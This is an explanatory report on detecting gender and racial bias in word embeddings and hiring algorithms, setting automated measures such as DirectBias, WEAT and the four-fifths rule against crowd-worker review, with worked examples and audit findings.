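# Human review as a check on bias in machine-learned models and datasets

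## Bias in learned models, and what a human reviewer adds

A machine-learned model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. When the examples come from people, as news articles and hiring records do, the model picks up patterns in how people write and decide, including patterns related to gender, ethnicity, age and religion. Bias means a systematic difference in how a model or dataset treats or portrays social groups. Researchers look for it either by using formulas that produce a score without anyone judging each case, or by asking people to examine the data, the model's associations or its decisions. Formulas are easy to run and repeat, so the case for human review depends on what people notice that formulas miss.

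### How a model learns social associations

The simplest case is the word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers (a vector), with similar lists for related words. Training software sets these numbers by going through a large body of text and adjusting them according to which words occur near each other. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding that word2vec, a widely used training program, had produced from Google News. It has 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. Simple arithmetic on these numbers can complete analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to", which gives "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", even though professional journalists wrote much of the text.

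The embedding places "nurse" nearer to the female words even though the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid and mention what departs from them, so a raw count of words that appear side by side would make "nurse" a male word. The embedding gives a different result because training takes account of the wider context around each word. Two words that appear in similar contexts can get similar vectors, even if they seldom appear together. A stereotype can therefore enter the table from thousands of sentences that never state it.

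The effect of a biased embedding depends on how it is used. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine choosing among 127 nearly identical web pages of computer science students at Carnegie Mellon University. The embedding ties computing terms more closely to male names, so an engine that relied on it would rank John's page above Mary's. Nobody measured this effect in a working search engine. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier research that measured more gender bias in models trained on gender-biased image datasets than in the datasets themselves.

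Past decisions are the other main route by which bias enters a model. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a recommender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The model predicts how well a CV matches a job posting, and the company trained it on replies from candidates whom its recruiters had contacted about earlier jobs. These replies exist only for people the recruiters chose to contact, so the recruiters' habits limit what the model can learn. The replies also reflect the candidates' own preferences. Leaving gender out of the data would not be enough to prevent gender bias, because job titles and education can carry much of the same information.

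### Four jobs for a reviewer

A system is human-in-the-loop when people's judgments are part of how it works or how it is tested. Kaya and Bogers use the term more narrowly, for systems in which a person influences every decision cycle. They contrast it with human-on-the-loop, where a supervisor watches and steps in when needed, and human-out-of-the-loop, where the machine acts alone because people lack the knowledge or the reaction time, as in collision detection. This scheme sorts systems by when a person acts. For bias, what the person has to do matters at least as much, and four rather different jobs are called review.

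Human reviewers can propose biases that nobody has measured yet. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that capture gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". The usual alternative is to have specialists list the biases to test. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) point out in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* that an expert who has the United States in mind may never think of caste, and would then miss an embedding's associations with certain Indian surnames.

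A reviewer can also judge what a machine has found. Swinger and colleagues' algorithm sorts first names into groups and lists the words that lie unusually close to each group. A statistical test can show that a link is stronger than chance would produce, but the researchers had to ask people whether the link matches a stereotype, meaning a belief about a group that is widely held in a society. Bolukbasi and colleagues compare proposing biases and judging them to recall and precision, the two standard checks on a search engine. Asking people to propose biases tests whether the machine's biases include the ones people know about, and asking them to judge tests whether they recognise the ones the machine reports.

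Human reviewers can also help rank the associations an algorithm finds, since it can return hundreds and an engineer will act on only a few. Crowd workers reviewing word pairs from the Google News embedding rated both nurse/surgeon and cupcakes/pizzas as gender stereotypes. Both findings may be accurate, but hardly anyone would consider them equally urgent. Swinger and colleagues collected ratings of offensiveness for this reason, and opened their paper with the terms that people rated both most offensive and most in line with society's biases.

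Finally, a reviewer can overrule a single decision. Recruiters at Jobindex see a slate of recommended candidates, which they may use, ignore or supplement with their own searches. Of the four jobs, only this one directly changes an outcome for a particular person. Bias is also hardest to see in this job, because it is a pattern across many cases and the reviewer handles them one at a time.

Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay through online platforms to do short tasks, do much of the reviewing in this field. Both teams that studied embeddings used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a researcher posts a question, several workers answer it independently, and the researcher combines their answers by some rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave each analogy to ten workers and accepted a verdict when at least five gave it. They used only workers based in the United States to keep the group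 fairly homogeneous. Both teams asked about society's stereotypes rather than the workers' own beliefs. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that stereotypes vary less from person to person than private biases do, and that people may be more comfortable describing their culture than themselves.

### Word embeddings and the gender direction

Two words are similar when their vectors, pictured as arrows, point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Researchers commonly scale every vector to length one. The cosine is then easy to compute: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products.

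In a toy embedding with two numbers per word, "she" might be (0.8, 0.6) and "he" (−0.8, 0.6). Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.6, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the gender direction, (1, 0). The first number of any word then measures how far the word leans towards "she" (positive) or "he" (negative), and the second holds everything else.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with the gender direction |
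|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.6 |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.6 |
| person | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The row for "person" is included to show that closeness to "she" is not in itself a sign of bias, since a word about human beings should be close to both pronouns. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, unequal distances indicate bias, but only for words with gender-neutral meanings, unlike "brother", which should be closer to "man" than to "woman".

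In a real embedding, no single column represents gender, so researchers have to find the direction that does. The difference between "she" and "he" is a reasonable first estimate. In the Google News embedding, it puts "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at one end of the list of occupations and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. But individual pairs are noisy because some words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" has a legal use that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the single direction that best summarises them. It accounted for most of the variation among them.

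The embeddings in these studies date from 2013 to 2018, and current systems are large language models. These models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, depending on the sentence around it. Their associations appear in the text they generate, which changes with the wording of the request, so nobody can list them all. The older embeddings are fixed tables. Software can compute the link between any name and any word in the table and print a sorted list, which a reviewer can check item by item without wondering whether a different prompt would have changed the results. This makes them unusually well suited to comparing a formula's results with people's judgments, as the later crowd experiments did, but the findings do not necessarily apply to chatbots. Researchers have extended embedding tests to whole sentences and to words in context, as *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded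 Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020) recounts, but the score then depends partly on which sentences the tester picks.

### The main automated measures

DirectBias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced, condenses the last column of the table into one number:

DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over every word w in N

Here N is a set of words that ought to be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, g is the gender direction, and c is an exponent that sets how strict the measure is. The measure takes the absolute value of each word's lean along g, raises it to the power c, and averages the results. For "nurse" and "engineer" with c = 1, this gives (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. Without the absolute values, the two leans would cancel and the embedding would appear free of bias. With c = 0, every word that leans at all counts as 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this value for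 settings such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. For comparison, two random vectors in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. The occupations therefore align with the gender direction somewhat less than twice as strongly as random vectors would. This is a real tendency, but a much weaker one than the toy example might suggest.

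The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, came from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. A later survey, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), calls it the most popular measure of bias in embeddings. Its model was a psychological test of people, the Implicit Association Test, which times participants as they link words to groups. A participant who is slower when the pairings run against a stereotype than when they follow it is presumed to hold the association. WEAT replaces response time with cosine similarity. It takes two equal-sized groups of names, X₁ and X₂, and two groups of words, A₁ and A₂, for example female and male names with words about family and about work. In the compact form that Swinger and colleagues give, with every vector at length one, the score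 is

s = (sum of X₁ − sum of X₂) · (mean of A₁ − mean of A₂)

where the dot stands for multiplying number by number and adding up. The score is high when the first names are closer to the first words than to the second, and the second names show the reverse. Put "she" and "he" in the place of the names and "nurse" and "engineer" in the place of the words, and the toy embedding gives (1.6, 0) · (1.2, 0) = 1.92. The same number comes from the table: 0.96 for "she" with "nurse", plus 0.96 for "he" with "engineer", minus the two cross-pairings, which are both 0.

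Because the score grows with the number of names, researchers usually convert it into an effect size, which expresses the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. Swinger and colleagues warn that the total combines several associations, so a large value may come from a strong tie in one pair, a strong tie in the other, or an unusually weak tie across them. The results of Caliskan and colleagues also need careful interpretation, because the known human associations they reproduced in an embedding trained on web text were of different kinds. Some were morally neutral, such as those about flowers and insects, and some were troubling, such as those about race and gender. Others matched the facts about how many women and men hold certain jobs or have certain first names.

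The other two measures apply to decisions. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and the lowest rate at which groups receive an outcome:

difference = highest group rate − lowest group rate

If a system shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the difference in selection rates is 0.06. The ratio of selection rates is the lower rate divided by the higher, or 24 / 30 = 0.8. The difference can also be calculated when groups choose an outcome rather than receive it, such as when a larger share of women than of men picks a certain answer.

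That value is the threshold of the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 1978), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. For example, an employer who hires two of four men and one of four women has a ratio of 0.5, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

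The difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can rank the same two systems in opposite order. If one system selects 90% of one group and 75% of the other, the rates differ by 15 percentage points, but their ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule. If a second system selects 3% and 2%, the rates differ by only 1 percentage point, but their ratio of 0.67 fails. Readers can miss this when a report gives only the difference or the ratio, without the underlying rates.

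The rule's legal standing in the United States is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the federal law against job discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Researchers can still use the ratio whatever happens to the rule. Kaya and Bogers use the 80% threshold only for illustration and note that a threshold from US practice may not suit Europe. They prefer to compare women and men only among qualified candidates, a variant called conditional demographic parity, which requires first deciding who counts as qualified.

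## What automated bias measures leave undecided

Before a bias formula can produce a number, people have to decide who counts as qualified, which words ought to be neutral, which groups to compare, and whether to examine jobs separately or together. Some of these decisions depend on what counts as bias, which a score cannot settle by itself, and this is part of the case for human review. Others turn out to be problems that a better formula can solve.

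### Definition and stereotype

Automated measures can give the same score to a word that is female by definition, such as "sister", and a word that applies to people of any gender, such as "nurse". If "sister" is added to the toy embedding with the vector (0.6, −0.8), its cosine with the gender direction is 0.6, the same as for "nurse". Comparing each word with the two pronouns doesn't separate them either. "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he", and "sister" has 0 with "she" and −0.96 with "he", so both words are 0.96 closer to "she".

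DirectBias avoids this problem only because someone has already removed words like "sister" from N, the set of words that ought to be neutral. With "nurse", "engineer" and "person" in N and c = 1, the score is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.4. Adding "sister" raises it to 0.45, although the embedding hasn't changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found it easier to list the gender-specific words and treat all the others as neutral. They began with 26,377 common words and phrases from the Google News embedding, looked each one up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and kept those whose definition included one of fourteen words, such as "female", "husband" or "daughter". They then sorted the hundreds of remaining candidates by hand. They removed "mating" because its definition mentions a male and a female but the word applies to both. They also removed "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment,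 because people of any gender wear one. Because they had web search in mind, they treated a word as neutral whenever they were in doubt. They ended up with 218 gender-specific words.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" calls its choice of gender-specific words partly subjective and says that the list should ideally suit the application. The list includes "beard", although some women have beards, and "estrogen", although men's bodies contain it. It also includes "diva", "handyman" and "housewife". A housewife is a woman by definition, but when the word embedding paired "housewife" with "shopkeeper", nine out of ten crowd workers called the pair a gender stereotype. A word that is gendered by definition and also carries a stereotype doesn't fit neatly into either category, gender-specific or neutral.

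The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples, and ran it on the rest of the three million entries. This brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific words. In the toy embedding, such a program could use the second number, which is positive for "nurse" and negative for "sister". The vectors may therefore contain the distinction, but the program needs labelled examples to find it. Its accuracy was above 99%, but a program that called every word neutral would do about as well. The F-score, which penalises both missed words and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.63. People had to judge only the first examples, but automating the rest introduced a fair number of mistakes.

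People who agree that a word is gender-neutral may still disagree about whether its association with one gender is a fault. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" could capture useful statistics for some applications. But they recommend erring on the side of neutrality, because a system that uses the link could amplify the stereotype. That recommendation depends on weighing a possible loss of accuracy against a possible harm, a trade-off that DirectBias does not measure.

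DirectBias also misses links between two neutral words, which is one reason bias can survive debiasing (altering an embedding to remove measured bias). In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a second formula for such cases, which removes the gender component from both words, rescales them to length one, and calculates how much of their original similarity disappears. The loss is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and about zero for "pitcher" and "softball", as one would hope, because softball teams have pitchers. The second formula clearly helps here, but the researchers could not check its percentages because they had no independent record of how much of each similarity comes from gender.

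### Groups and words that someone has to name

WEAT compares only the lists a researcher supplies, and a hiring audit covers only the groups someone decided to count. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces hiring decisions. In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), the auditing firm BABL AI passed Harver's platform for scoring job candidates. Harver had calculated selection rates by gender and by race or ethnicity, the minimum under the law, but not by nine other categories, including age, disability and religion. BABL AI says the audit does not certify the platform as free of bias.

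Some of the groups that Harver did count were tiny, such as the twelve Asian applicants and two Native American applicants. The lowest ratio the audit reports, 0.75 for men of two or more races, is below four-fifths but is based on eight people. An auditor could ask for more categories and more data, and software can find groups that nobody named, as Swinger and colleagues' algorithm does using first names.

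The words chosen to represent a group also affect the result. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. The researchers then imagined a scholar studying whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They trained one embedding on 197,000 Goodreads reviews of romance novels and another on 136,000 Goodreads reviews of history and biography. In each, they measured how close six published lists of "female" words were to a set of unpleasant words.

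All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied widely. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres, and others showed a large one. Two scholars could therefore study the same reviews and reach different conclusions because they used different lists. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third with jobs such as "baker", "nanny" and "librarians". A scholar who used the list of jobs would be measuring how reviewers write about those jobs as well as about women. Embeddings trained on small collections tend to be noisy, but Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the much larger Google News embedding.

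They also tested the pairs that define the gender direction. Using an embedding trained on *New York Times* articles, they kept Bolukbasi and colleagues' words but shuffled the pairing, so "she" might no longer go with "he". With the original pairs, one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, with "herself" and "pregnant" at one end and "himself" and "baseball" at the other. After shuffling, no direction dominated, and "father" and "mother" appeared at the same end. With words for social class, however, shuffled pairs produced a direction that accounted for more of the variation than the one from sensible pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". A direction can therefore account for much of the variation without representing what the researcher intended.

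Some word lists contain the stereotypes that researchers want to measure. A published list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", which could inflate the score of any group that people describe by weight or age. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether text links women to housework would be partly circular. Lists of Black and White surnames both include "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno scored how far apart a measure places two lists, and this pair scored 0.05 out of a possible 1.

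They recommend that researchers trace where a list came from, compare it with alternatives, and publish it with the reasons for each choice. Software can do the comparison, which would have revealed the unstable result for history and biography. But the comparison would not show whether "wrinkled" belongs in a list of words for ugliness.

### Differences that disappear in a pooled result

A measure can also miss a disparity by combining cases that should be measured separately. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 80 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for one job, and 50 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men for another. Across both jobs, it recommends 130 of 200 women and 130 of 200 men, so the demographic parity difference is zero. Within each job, however, the lower rate is 0.625 of the higher one, well below the four-fifths threshold.

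Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling had hidden disparities in real hiring data. They used records from pymetrics, whose software screens applicants using online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. To build a model for a client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Applicants who were not recommended were unlikely to be considered further.

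The researchers first pooled all the positions, as pymetrics' own researchers had done in an earlier analysis, and then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a racial group if the group fell below the four-fifths threshold and the gap was statistically significant. They tested a group only at positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms by chance, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

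| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Shortfall in recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
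| White | 58.3% | 1 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The pooled rates pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, but the separate tests flag dozens of positions. A group's shortfall is the number of additional applications pymetrics would have recommended if the group had matched the most-recommended group's rate at each flagged position. Asian applicants have the largest shortfall, about 29,000 applications, partly because pymetrics received about five times as many applications from them as from Black applicants. As a share of all the group's applications, the shortfall is larger for Black applicants (7.5%) than for Asian applicants (3.8%). Asian applicants submitted 115,317 applications to flagged positions, so their recommendation rate there was on average about 25 percentage points below that of the most-recommended group.

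Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains the hidden gap with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In the study's counts, dilution appears to matter more than cancelling. Eighty-two positions disadvantaged Black applicants, but only four had adverse impact on White applicants, so there were few strong gaps in the opposite direction to offset them. Most positions fell short of the threshold for adverse impact, and pooling them with the flagged ones lowered the average gap.

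Few positions had adverse impact by gender alone, with 17 affecting women and one affecting men. But when race and gender were combined, the positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole.

The shortfall counts recommendations, not jobs, because the researchers did not know whom the employers hired. They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the work. Because about 60% of applicants had not reported their race, the researchers expect their figures to understate the total impact. The study does not establish why the gaps arose. In an interview (Smith's *Q&A*, 2026), Bana guesses that some behaviours in the games act as proxies for race and adds that the firms' existing workforces, on which pymetrics trained the models, were probably not very diverse.

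### What a better measure can fix

The pymetrics study is hard to use as an argument for human review because a finer calculation exposed the disparity, not a person examining the system's recommendations. According to Bommasani and colleagues, external researchers had earlier inspected seven models in a study that pymetrics funded and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A reviewer checking applicants one by one would probably have seen nothing wrong either, since the models used game results, not names or stated race.

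Pooling is a failure of detection because the calculation missed a disparity that was in the data. An audit that omits age fails in the same way, as does a comparison that rests on one unstable word list. The remedy is to calculate more, with separate results for each position, additional groups or several word lists. Each further division leaves fewer people to compare, as with the eight men in Harver's audit, so this remedy has a limit, but a panel of reviewers would face the same shortage of data.

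Other disagreements remain even when the calculation is correct. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They defend this with the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. It could recommend men and women at equal rates overall, but hardly anyone would call it fair. The formula works equally well when positions are pooled, so the reason for separating them has to come from a view about what fairness in hiring requires.

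The legal dispute over the guidelines is also about what unequal outcomes mean. The Justice Department objects that the guidelines made employers liable for such outcomes regardless of likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. That objection would stand even if every audit's arithmetic were correct. Withdrawing the guidelines would not settle the dispute, because private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the disparate-impact provisions of the underlying statute, as the National Law Review points out. Even under those provisions, Bommasani and colleagues note, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law.

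Questions like these require judgment, but it need not come from crowd workers. Lawyers, regulators and researchers already make such judgments, sometimes in places few readers will look, such as a word list in an appendix. Asking more people is most useful when the answer depends on how a society understands a word or how much an association matters to the people it describes. Bolukbasi and colleagues could decide among themselves that "handyman" is male by definition, but they could only find out whether other people hear a stereotype in the word by asking them.

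## Crowd ratings of gender stereotypes in word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to suggest words, as a check on recall, and to judge the embedding's output, as a check on precision. Recall here is the share of people's stereotypes that the embedding contains, and precision is the share of the embedding's associations that people recognise as stereotypes. An embedding that contained every stereotype people can name, along with hundreds of associations that nobody recognises, would have high recall but low precision.

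### Words the crowd supplied and occupations it rated

For the test of recall, workers listed words that are male or female by definition, and words that are stereotypically male or female. The researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions of each kind, for a total of 100 definitional and 100 stereotyped words. They counted a female word as correctly classified if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he", and a male word if its vector was closer to "he". This test classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped words correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Nine other pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", scored between 75% and 93%.

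These are good results, but they cover only the best-known stereotypes, because only words that many workers thought of made the list. The questionnaire also gave examples, including "football" and "janitor" for men and "sewing" and "nurse" for women, and some workers may have repeated them.

Occupations were a harder test because the list included jobs with no strong stereotype. Ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, which gave it a score out of ten. The crowd's ranking of the occupations had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their order along the embedding's line from "she" to "he", where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The embedding and the crowd broadly agreed, with many exceptions. A second embedding, built from web pages with a different program, GloVe, matched the Google News ranking much more closely, at 0.81. The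 exceptions are therefore unlikely to be mostly accidents of one embedding. They may reflect something that news and web text have in common, or the roughness of a score based on ten people.

### How the analogy generator works

An analogy puzzle normally supplies three words and asks for the fourth, so whoever picks the third word decides where to look for bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a generator that needs only "she" and "he". It searches the vocabulary for pairs of words, x and y, that differ from each other in the same way, using the formula

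score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y are at most δ apart, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the step from y to x runs parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The limit δ (delta) keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, the best female partner for most words would be "her", because "her" is much more feminine than they are. The researchers set δ to 1, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two words when their vectors have length one. Two random vectors of that length are usually close to a right angle and about 1.41 apart.

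In the toy embedding, "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" is at (−0.6, 0.8). Their difference, (1.2, 0), is parallel to the gender direction, but the words are too far apart (1.2), so the pair scores 0. "Surgeon", at (−0.28, 0.96), is about 0.89 from "nurse", and that pair scores 0.98. The generator would return nurse/surgeon, two jobs that are close in meaning and differ mainly in gender.

An older rule selects word pairs whose difference matches "she" minus "he" in length as well as direction. When the researchers tried this rule, it produced pairs such as "seventh inning" and "eighth inning", or "east" and "west", which have no obvious connection with gender.

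### What the workers said about the analogies

Ten workers answered yes or no to whether each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that for 72 pairs, at least five workers judged the analogy appropriate, and for 29 pairs (19%), at least five saw a stereotype. The appropriate pairs included waitress/waiter and sister/brother. Nine workers saw a stereotype in sewing/carpentry, and midwife/doctor was the only pair in which all ten saw one.

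The stated threshold doesn't quite match the published votes. Twenty-nine pairs have six or more stereotype votes, and 38 pairs (25%) have five or more. A pair could also count towards both totals. For example, six workers accepted hairdresser/barber as a sensible analogy and five called it a stereotype.

The 19% corresponds to precision, but a low figure doesn't mean the generator failed, because it looks for gender differences of any kind. About half of its list consists of pairs such as queen/king that differ by definition. The figure also doesn't mean that 19% of the embedding is stereotyped, because the workers saw only the top-ranked pairs. The instructions may have raised some of the votes, since they gave doctor/nurse as an example of a stereotype, and four of the seven pairs with nine or more votes were about medical jobs.

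An earlier workshop paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, used a longer list of 1,000 pairs that included names and brands. All ten workers saw a stereotype in hockey/figure skating and in Hummer/minivan, while none saw one in 505 of the pairs, including Allan/Lorna. Workers called a pair stereotyped in 21% of their judgments and nonsensical in 32%. The 21% is a share of individual judgments, whereas the later paper's 19% is a share of pairs that passed a threshold, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Counted as individual judgments, the stereotype votes on the later paper's 150 pairs come to about 26%. A lower share is expected in the longer list, since it reaches further down the ranking.

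### How the software limits what reviewers see

The generator always returns two different words, and the standard analogy solver has a similar restriction. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the usual code prevents the solver from returning any of the three words in the question. It cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", wherever the embedding places these words. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the solver returned "doctor", and it completed the computer programmer analogy with "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

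The solver's answers without the ban on repeating input words don't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the ban, the solver often repeats a word where it shouldn't, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The famous analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is therefore weak evidence for or against bias. It came from the standard solver and could not have been among the 150 pairs that the crowd rated, because the generator of those pairs used only the 50,000 most frequent entries and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

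That cutoff affected other pairs as well. Nissim and colleagues ran the 2016 formula on "man is to doctor as woman is to" with different settings. The original settings gave "midwife", a vocabulary of 25,000 words gave "nurse", one of 100,000 gave "gynecologist", and a smaller δ of 0.8 gave "doctors". The crowd's list started from "she" and "he", so its entries may not change in exactly the same way. Still, a larger vocabulary might have kept the one pair that every worker called a stereotype from reaching them.

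The result also depends on the starting pair. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured which way 320 occupations from the 2016 list lean, using ten pairs of gender words. With common measures, only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way for all ten pairs. The form of the word could also reverse the result. For example, "surgeon" leans male when measured against "she" and "he", but "surgeons" leans female.

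This seems to conflict with the 2016 test, in which the same ten pairs classified most of the crowd's words correctly. The results probably differ because the two tests used different kinds of words. Workers had suggested words with strong and familiar associations, while many occupations lie near the middle, where a small change can move them to the other side. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) found a similar pattern in a survey of 247 crowd workers about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, teenagers and thugs. Embeddings matched the survey best for beliefs that were extreme and widely shared. They also matched beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race, so the 2016 results are a poor guide to how well an embedding captures racial stereotypes.

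### Comparisons with job statistics and word associations

An embedding that puts "nurse" near "she" might simply reflect that most nurses are women. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation by comparing occupations' positions in the Google News embedding with the share of women in each job, taken from US census data, and with the crowd's stereotype scores, supplied by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

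The crowd's scores accounted for 66% of the variation in how far occupations lean towards one gender in the embedding, and the census figures for 41%. When Garg and colleagues used both together to predict this lean, the crowd's scores still helped, but the census figures no longer added anything detectable. The embedding also tended to place occupations further towards the female words if the crowd considered them more female than their share of women would suggest.

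The embedding thus follows what people believe about jobs more closely than who does them. The job figures still matter, because people may form their stereotypes partly by noticing who holds which job. Garg and colleagues reused the 2016 ratings, so we can't tell from their result whether other people would have given similar ones.

Du, Wu and Lan (2019) supply more independent evidence in *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*. They used a public collection of word associations, in which participants saw a word and wrote down the first words that came to mind. After cleaning, the collection held about 3.7 million responses from 83,863 people. The task was not about gender or stereotypes, so participants had little reason to give the answers a researcher might hope for.

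Du and colleagues linked each word to the responses people gave to it, forming a network of 12,217 words. They labeled the words in ten pairs, such as "he" and "she", as male and female and let these labels spread along the links, more strongly where more people had made the connection. A word's score depends on how much of each label reaches it. "Building", for example, gets a male score, partly because people link both buildings and men with "tall".

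These scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the 2016 crowd ratings, compared with 0.57 for scores from a word embedding that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia. (A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation, less than the 66% that Garg and colleagues report for the Google News embedding.) The ratings that ten paid workers gave each occupation agree fairly well with associations from tens of thousands of people doing a different task, so the questionnaire's examples or the workers' guesses about its purpose probably did not produce most of the pattern.

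### Debiasing by neutralizing and equalizing

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias, and asked the crowd to check the result. Their main method, hard debiasing, removes the gender component from every word except those on the hand-built gender-specific list, such as "sister". This step, called neutralizing, sets a word's component along the gender direction to zero and rescales the vector to length one. In the toy embedding, "nurse" moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8) and then to (0, 1). "Engineer" ends up at the same point because the toy embedding has only one other dimension. The real embedding has 299 others, which keep the two words distinct.

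A neutralized word can still be closer to one word in a gender pair than the other, because the pair can differ in ways besides gender. If "waitress" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "waiter" at (0, 1), the neutralized "nurse" has a cosine of 0.6 with "waitress" and 1 with "waiter". The second step, equalizing, gives both words in the pair the average of their non-gender parts and places them at equal distances on either side of the centre. The average of 0.6 and 1 is 0.8, so "waitress" moves to (0.6, 0.8) and "waiter" to (−0.6, 0.8). "Nurse" then has a cosine of 0.8 with each.

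Equalizing can also erase useful differences, such as the legal sense of "grandfather", which would help a program that predicts text. The researchers therefore offered a softer version that balances removing gender against keeping the original distances between words. It removed less of the bias than hard debiasing, judging by the crowd's ratings. Hard debiasing barely harmed the embedding's general quality, as scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by less than half a point.

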